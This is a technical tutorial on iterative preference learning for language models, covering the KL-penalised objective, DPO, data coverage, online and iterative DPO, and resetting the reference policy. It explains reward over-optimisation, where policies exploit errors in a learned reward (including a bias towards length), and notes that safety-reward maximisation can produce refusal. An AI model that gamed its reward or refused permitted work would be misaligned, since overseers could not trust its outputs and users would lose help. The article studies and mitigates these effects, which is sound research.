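# Iterative learning from pairwise preferences under a KL penalty

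## Learning from comparisons while staying close to a reference model

Iterative preference learning is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. In each round of training, the developers generate pairs of answers, a labeller marks the better answer in each pair, and an update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones preferred. A penalty on the distance between the model and a fixed starting point, measured as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the model from drifting too far. The methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and Anthropic used to build ChatGPT and Claude, and use most of its mathematics.

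A language model receives a prompt, $x$, and produces an answer, $y$. It gives each possible answer a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a *policy*. Answers consist of many tokens (words or pieces of words), but the theory can treat a whole answer as a single choice. Before preference learning starts, developers normally train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The KL penalty measures distance from this policy, which stays fixed. The model in round $t$ is the *current policy*, $\pi_t$.

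The labeller may be a person, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or another language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than example answers written by experts, which is partly why this kind of data is popular.

We can work through most of the algebra with one small example. A prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but B is the better answer, with a reward of 1 compared with 0 for A.

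### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all the work in this field borrows one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that the labeller prefers one answer to another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

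In the example, B wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73% of the time. Labellers who follow this model make mistakes more often when the two answers are close in quality.

Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes no probability, and comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward for a prompt. The curve also flattens quickly. A difference of 5 produces a win rate above 99%, so distinguishing a large gap from an even larger one takes many labels. The model also rules out cycles, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

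The usual way to recover the rewards is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function under which the recorded labels were most probable. With $y^+$ for the winner and $y^-$ for the loser of each pair in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

If B wins $w$ of $n$ comparisons with A, the fitted reward difference is $\log\frac{w}{n-w}$. Seventy-three wins in a hundred give 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.23. If B wins every comparison, the fitted difference is infinite, which happens 39% of the time with only three comparisons. For real prompts, developers fit $r$ with a language model that has an extra layer producing a single number.

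### The KL-penalised objective

Given a reward, the obvious policy is the one that always produces the highest-scoring answer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason not to want it: a model that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse to answer at all. Rafailov and colleagues add that a learned reward is accurate only near the data on which it was trained, and that unrestrained maximisation collapses the model's variety into a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving:

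$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a small $\beta$ allows $\pi$ to move far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

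This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Writing out both terms and pulling the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

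$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

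The factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for B and 1 for A. At $\beta = 0.5$ the unnormalised weights are $0.1 \times e^{2} \approx 0.74$ for B and 0.9 for A, so B has a probability of 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor for B is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and A's probability is close to zero.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B under $\pi^*$ | $J(\pi^*)$ | $J$ of always answering B | $J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
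| 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, a model that always gives the better answer scores worse than the reference policy. The choice of $\beta$ therefore determines which policies score well, and results at one value may not hold at another. Xiong and colleagues use 0.1 in their experiments, and Rafailov and colleagues try values from 0.05 to 5 in one of theirs.

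The last formula also gives a way to measure learning over many rounds. The policy $\pi_t$ used in round $t$ falls short of the optimum by $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)$, which for a single prompt is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^*)$. *Regret* is the sum of these shortfalls over all rounds. In the example at $\beta = 0.5$, a learner that stayed at the reference policy would add about 0.15 to its regret each round, reaching 1.5 after ten rounds. If a method learns, its regret should grow much more slowly than the number of rounds.

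### Direct Preference Optimization

Classical RLHF works in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then maximise $J$ with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This second stage is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for $\pi^*$ makes it possible to skip the separate reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

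$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about labels that contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi$ and applying maximum likelihood gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

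$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives B 4.51 times its reference probability and A 0.61 times. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 2, and half of that is 1, which matches the true reward gap.

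The policy's *implicit reward* is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner $y^+$ and lowers that of the loser $y^-$, with weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+))$. The weight is one half at the start, when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and falls towards 0 for pairs it already ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the model could degenerate.

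In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. When summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The paper's method collects comparisons once, by drawing two answers per prompt from the reference policy and having people label which is better, and then trains on them. Iterative DPO repeats this process with new pairs in each round.

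DPO has the same weakness as maximum likelihood on small samples. If B won every recorded comparison with A, the loss keeps falling as the probability of A goes to zero. This happens whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty in $J$ does not keep that probability above zero.

### Why a fixed dataset can fail

If both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, only 18% of the pairs compare A with B, and the other 82% compare an answer with itself. A hundred pairs then yield about 18 useful labels, and the standard error of the reward difference rises from 0.23 to about 0.53.

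Rarer answers cause more trouble. Suppose the reference policy also gives an answer C, whose true reward is 0, with probability 0.001, leaving A at 0.9 and B at 0.099. A dataset of a thousand pairs will contain C about twice, so its fitted reward is close to a guess and could come out as 2. At $\beta = 0.5$ this error does little harm, since the policy that maximises the learned reward under the KL penalty gives C about 3% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the corresponding policy gives C more than 99% of the time, so its average learned reward is nearly 2 while its average true reward is nearly 0.

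This is *reward over-optimisation*. Optimisation favours answers with a high learned reward, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Overrated answers are most common where the data are thin, and a policy moves towards those regions as it moves away from the reference policy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" reward) as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed $d(c - kd)$ when they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score,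 and $d(c - k\log d)$ under reinforcement learning. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $c$ and $k$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL distance. They warn that this may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward estimate without improving the estimate.

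Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts replacing the gold score.

The data lack *coverage*, which is how well they represent the answers that good policies would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage through the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Global coverage holds if this ratio is at most some constant for every policy and every answer. With only A and B, the constant is 10, because a policy can give B at most ten times as often as the reference policy does. With C, it is 1,000. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL distance of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

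A small KL distance does not stop a policy from giving some answers far more often than the reference model does. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy at a KL distance of 1 can give some answer 1% of the time and still exceed the reference probability of that answer by a factor of around $e^{100}$. But for the optimal policy, this factor is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. That limit is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Factors of this kind appear throughout the theory and make small values of $\beta$ hard to handle.

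Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF with an explicit reward model and a KL penalty computed on the current policy's own answers. The difference arises because, if no recorded comparison involves answer C, shrinking the probabilities of A and B by a common factor and giving the remainder to C leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Only a KL penalty computed on the current policy's answers would detect this shift.

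*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much a larger fixed dataset can help. For any method restricted to $n$ pairs from the reference policy, the KL error on the hardest problems shrinks no faster than a coverage coefficient divided by $n$, and that coefficient can be exponentially large.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask instead how much $M$ comparisons can increase the true reward. In their model the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The $\log M$ term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, nothing is known about the rest, and the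 best of $2M$ normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. Setting $K$ much larger than $\log M$ therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimisation.

Returns on data diminish sharply under this law. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4. Their measurements, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller, are clearly inconsistent with growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less clearly. The theory also assumes that all the pairs are chosen in advance, without information about the rewards. It leaves open what happens when earlier labels guide the choice of later pairs, which iterative methods depend on.

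### Buying labels during training

A learner can respond to an uncertain reward estimate in two ways. One is pessimism, which lowers the estimate where data are scarce so that the policy avoids those answers. This is the natural choice when no more labels are available, but it never reveals that a rarely seen answer is excellent. The other is to have the labeller judge such answers.

Xiong and colleagues define three settings by whether new preference labels are collected during training. *Offline* learning uses a fixed set of labels, *online* learning collects new ones during training, and *hybrid* learning starts from an existing dataset and adds to it. The hybrid setting is close to industrial practice: by their account, Meta began the preference training of Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own. PPO against a frozen reward model counts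 as offline under these definitions because it receives no new information about preferences, even though the policy keeps generating new answers.

Other authors use the words differently. Song and colleagues and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) use "online" to mean training on samples from the current policy, so the same PPO run counts as online. A claim that online methods beat offline ones may therefore be about fresh labels, fresh answers or both. When the labeller is a method's main expense, the definition based on labels is more useful.

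Offline learning remains common because human feedback is costly and slow, so developers usually fix the dataset beforehand, as Kim and colleagues observe. They add that feedback from AI systems removes this obstacle. However, repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

In most published experiments, a reward model or another language model labels the new answers instead of a person. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, treat the scores of UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, as the truth. Labelling this way is cheap and consistent, and it lets researchers measure over-optimisation directly. But when researchers generate labels by feeding the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model by construction, so the experiment cannot test whether people's preferences fit it.

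When a language model acts as the judge, a gap of a few percentage points between two methods can also depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that people preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked it to consider conciseness, and 47% when it did not, which reverses the result. GPT-4 was still a reasonable substitute for human judges, since it agreed with people on individual pairs about as often as people agreed with one another.

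When new labels are available, the methods differ chiefly in how they choose which two answers the labeller compares next. Xiong and colleagues name the choice of the two policies that supply these answers as the main technical challenge of learning in rounds. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, A and B appear together in 18% of pairs when both answers come from the reference policy, in fewer than one pair in a thousand when both come from the optimal policy, and in 90% when one comes from each. Real prompts have far more than two answers, and the most informative comparison may involve one that neither policy gives often. Some methods therefore add an exploration bonus, a term in the training objective that favours answers of uncertain quality.

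## Online and iterative DPO: both answers from the current model

The simplest sampling rule is to draw both answers in a pair from the current policy. As the policy improves, so do the answers the labeller compares. Developers did this before DPO existed, using human labellers and updating the policy with PPO.

### Rounds with human labels

Early projects, including OpenAI's 2020 work on summarisation and Anthropic's 2022 work on a chat assistant, collected labels in rounds. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, they did this because a reward model trained on the starting model's answers becomes unreliable as the policy reaches higher rewards.

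*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, which ran on a roughly weekly cycle. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest models. The team added these comparisons to its existing ones, trained new preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) on the mixture, and trained new policies against those models.

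To see what the fresh data added, they examined three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The first came mostly from early models not yet trained with RLHF. The second included rejection sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The third came from the policies trained in rounds. Average quality, as scored by the final preference model, rose from each set to the next, and the later sets held far more answers near the top of the range, which a preference model needs in order to tell a good answer from an excellent one.

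These scores are weak evidence by themselves, because training pushes a policy towards whatever preference models reward. But crowdworkers also clearly preferred the models trained in rounds to models trained only on the static dataset.

The policies also moved far from the starting model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's measurements, in which the average ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ passed $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during training. No dataset of realistic size sampled from the starting model could contain answers that it gives so rarely.

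Anthropic and Meta both sampled in ways that make the two answers differ more, so that the label carries more information. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic took the two answers from snapshots of the policy at different points in training. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unusual answers more likely when it is higher. Meta's updates combined rejection sampling with PPO, and for the Llama 3 chat models of 2024 it also used DPO.

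Most work published after these projects uses a model to do the labelling. The KL penalty has also become optional in some kinds of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability. The paper's examples come mainly from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and there is no learned reward to over-optimise.

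### Frequent updates or large batches

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) lists three steps in a round, the last two being reward modelling and policy optimisation. DPO merges these two, so each round takes much less compute. Two versions are in common use, and they differ in how often the policy changes.

Guo and colleagues introduced *online DPO* in 2024 as part of a framework called Online AI Feedback. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the procedure:

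1. Take a prompt $x$ and draw two answers from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Ask a language model which answer is better, and call the winner $y^+$ and the loser $y^-$.
3. Update the policy on this pair with the DPO loss, measuring both log-ratios from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Return to the first step with the updated policy.

The loss is the same as in offline DPO, but both answers in each pair come from the current model $\pi_t$ instead of a fixed dataset. The same loop works with other losses, such as one that replaces the logarithm with a squared error.

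In the example with answers A and B, 18% of pairs initially compare A with B, the same share as in a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, this share rises to about 50% as the policy approaches the optimum.

The gradient treats the two answers as fixed data, so it accounts for how an update changes their probabilities but not for how it changes which answers the model will generate next. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises online DPO for this, arguing that its losses were taken from offline training and had not been properly adapted to data generated by the policy itself. The paper also objects to binary labels because they don't record how much better the preferred answer is. A language model can instead score each answer, and the paper's method learns from these scores.

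Theorists usually study a version of online DPO that keeps all earlier preference pairs. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a loop that adds one labelled pair to the dataset each round, then finds the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far. Fully refitting a large model after every label would take far too much compute.

*Iterative DPO* collects many pairs before each update:

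1. Draw a large batch of prompts and generate answers to all of them with $\pi_t$.
2. Label a pair of answers for each prompt.
3. Add the new pairs to the dataset.
4. Run DPO, often for more than one pass over the data, to obtain $\pi_{t+1}$.

Developers typically stop after a few rounds. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, justify the large batches by the cost of updating a language model. Batches are also convenient for labelling, because people or models can judge thousands of pairs in parallel. However, the data go stale within a round, because the pairs come from the policy at the start of the round and the policy has changed by the time it trains on the last of them.

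Published recipes carry out these steps differently. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the supervised version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. In each round, the current model writes 16 answers per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the preferred answer. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

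### An open recipe

Dong and colleagues, at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, wrote *RLHF Workflow* to give people outside the large companies a version of iterative DPO they could reproduce. Its practical recipe differs substantially from the textbook algorithm.

The starting model is Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the data) on public instruction datasets. This fine-tuned model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout. The labeller is an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a broad mixture of public preference datasets.

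They also trained a model that reads two answers together and predicts the winner. On RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer, it scored 94.7% on reasoning questions against 86.4% for the reward model, and the two were within two points of each other in the other categories. They still used the reward model, because ranking eight answers takes only eight scores, whereas comparing every pair would take 28 judgements, and because a length penalty is easy to subtract from a score.

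Training used 60,000 prompts in three rounds of 20,000. For each prompt, the current policy wrote eight answers, four at temperature 1.0 and four at 0.7. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 16.) The reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst became the pair. Pairs with identical answers were dropped. DPO then ran for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$.

Each round continued from the previous round's weights instead of restarting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Restarting would mean training on 20,000 pairs, then 40,000, then 60,000, for a total of 120,000, whereas continuing means training only on the 20,000 new pairs each round, for a total of 60,000. This fits their report that continuing halved the training time, and they saw no loss of performance.

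Picking the best and worst of eight answers produces a useful pair more often than drawing two answers. In the example with A and B, the pair is useful whenever both appear among the answers drawn. At the reference policy, this happens 57% of the time with eight answers and 18% with two. The method requires generating eight answers per pair instead of two, which matters little when a model does the labelling but would matter if people had to rank the answers.

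This selection also changes what DPO learns. DPO infers the size of the reward gap from how often B beats A. A reward model that ranks B above A does so every time, so the loss keeps pushing the probability of A towards zero. As a result, $\beta = 0.1$ no longer sets a fixed endpoint for the policy. How far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, which are not part of the theory. The best of eight is also more likely than a random answer to be one that the reward model overrates, because it was chosen for its high score.

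The result was a clear improvement on chat benchmarks:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |

Language models judge the answers in all three tests. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard report how often the judge prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

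The offline and iterative models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The iterative model scored 80.7% on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), compared with 79.8% for the offline model, but 60.4% on TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to common misconceptions, compared with 61.8%. Dong and colleagues think these abilities come from earlier stages of training and iterative DPO helps the model use them. They also describe the gain in conversation as partly a change of style.

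The choice of labeller mattered as much as the repeated rounds of training. When they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, whose scores Xiong and colleagues had treated as ground truth, three rounds of iterative DPO reached 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, below their offline model, and 24.3% on Arena-Hard, slightly above it. UltraRM is weaker at reasoning and favours long answers more strongly. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, compared with 0.06 for their own reward model.

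Even a correlation of 0.06 had an effect after three rounds, and the trained model wrote much longer answers than the starting model. A small penalty per character, applied when ranking the answers, shortened them by 42% on average. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.3% to 38.1% but lowered the Arena-Hard score, which had no correction for length, from 29.1% to 22.1%. A different configuration of the AlpacaEval judge gave the model trained without the penalty 37.2% instead of 31.3%. That 5.9-point difference is not much smaller than the nine-point advantage over offline DPO.

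These rounds also add no human judgement, because the frozen reward model was trained on existing public preference datasets. The recipe is online in Xiong and colleagues' sense only if the reward model counts as the labeller. Dong and colleagues conjecture that it works because judging answers generalises better than writing them, so a reward model can correctly rank answers that a policy trained on the same data would not have produced. They cite an earlier project in which a labeller with 0.4 billion parameters, trained on diverse preference data, was enough to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

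Pairs with a wide gap also become less useful as training goes on, because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and the best and worst of eight answers are often easy to tell apart. In its later rounds, *Just Say What You Want* (2024) instead raises the quality of the losing answers so that the model has to learn finer distinctions. This makes labelling harder, because the labeller errs most often when two answers are close in quality.

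### Keeping or resetting the reference policy

Dong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference in every round, so the KL penalty limited the total distance from that model. *Just Say What You Want* instead resets the reference policy each round to the model from the end of the previous one, which means the penalty limits only how far the model moves within a round.

We can calculate the difference exactly if every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same. Let $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model. With a fixed reference, every round has the same optimal policy, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and further rounds only help the learner to find it. With resets, round $t$ measures the penalty from $\pi_t$, so the formula for the optimal policy gives

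$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each round multiplies in another factor of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} = \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the optimal policy for a single round with the coefficient $\beta/k$, so three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ act like one round at about 0.033. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000, after one round, and by at most $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, after three.

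In the example with A and B at $\beta = 0.5$, resets soon produce a policy that the original objective would reject:

| Rounds | Probability of B, fixed reference | Probability of B, with resets | Equivalent $\beta$ | Original $J$, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

The last column measures the penalty from the original model at $\beta = 0.5$. The reference policy scores 0.10 on that scale, so two rounds of resets already do worse than no training. Resets defeat the penalty if the developer wanted it to preserve the original model's behaviour, but they are reasonable if its only purpose was to keep each update within the range where the reward estimate is reliable, and new labels then extend that range.

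In practice the reward estimate changes between rounds. If round $i$ uses the estimate $\hat r_i$, the same substitution gives $\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\exp\big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat r_i(y)/\beta\big)$, which is the optimal policy for the average estimate with KL coefficient $\beta/k$. Averaging partly cancels independent errors in the estimates, but it doesn't remove a bias that the labeller repeats in every round, such as a preference for long answers, and the smaller coefficient amplifies that bias.

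If this were the only effect of resets, a developer could skip them and choose a smaller $\beta$ instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained policies against a separate learned reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

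One comparison on Pythia 1B, a small open model, was between a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ and a run without resets at $\beta = 0.06$, which the formula makes equivalent after five resets. At that point the learned rewards were about the same, as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. None of the fixed values of $\beta$ tried did as well as resets. A schedule that lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ did better than a constant $\beta$, but still not as well as resets.

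Their explanation depends on how the policy changes during training, which the formula doesn't describe. Just after a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. If training continues after the reward has levelled off, the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. They argue that narrow peaks in a learned reward are often errors, so a policy in a flat region is less likely to be exploiting one. In their runs, the reward model's prediction error on the policy's own answers fell as the gradients shrank. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text exactly.

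The benefit appeared with GRPO but hardly at all with DPO. The figures below show how often the true reward favoured the model's summary over a reference summary:

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

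Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model, and so no narrow reward peaks for the policy to exploit. Resets did not reliably help GRPO either on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. They did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three models and worse for the other two. For the largest model, resets scored 49.2% and the KL penalty 52.8%.

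In iterative DPO, the best-supported effect of resetting the reference is that it changes the effective $\beta$. Comparing a run with resets to a run with a fixed reference at the same nominal $\beta$ therefore also compares two different penalties.

### When the good answer never comes up

Sampling new answers from the current policy helps only if they sometimes include the ones worth learning about. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can otherwise make no progress for an exponentially long time. Their counterexample has a single prompt with two answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward ½. The reference policy gives the good answer with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Training starts from this policy and labels one pair per round.

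In the first round, both answers are the bad one with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss are then equal, so the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy. Training on this pair therefore leaves the policy at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the next round starts from there. For small $\varepsilon$, the chance that both answers are bad in each of the first $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds is about 37%.

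Staying put is costly. A policy that always gave the good answer would pay a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$ and so score 7/8. The reference policy scores $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. As long as $\beta$ is below about 0.18, $\varepsilon$ is less than one half and the shortfall is at least 1/8. So with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for

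$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon} = \tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)} \text{ rounds}.$$

| $\beta$ | Probability of the good answer under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 134,000 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in *RLHF Workflow* and many other experiments, the bound is uninformative because almost any method needs more than two labels. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bound requires a prohibitive number of labels.

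Online DPO can still miss a good answer for a long time at $\beta = 0.1$. The waiting time depends on how rare the good answer is, and $\beta$ determines how rare an answer can be while still being worth its KL penalty. The proof's constants, chosen for convenience, make the good answer only modestly rare. Suppose instead that the bad answer has reward 0 and that the reference policy gives the good one about once in 6,300 answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would give the good answer 78% of the time, and the reference policy falls 0.15 short of the optimum. By the same argument, online DPO has a 37% chance of missing the good answer for about 3,200 rounds.

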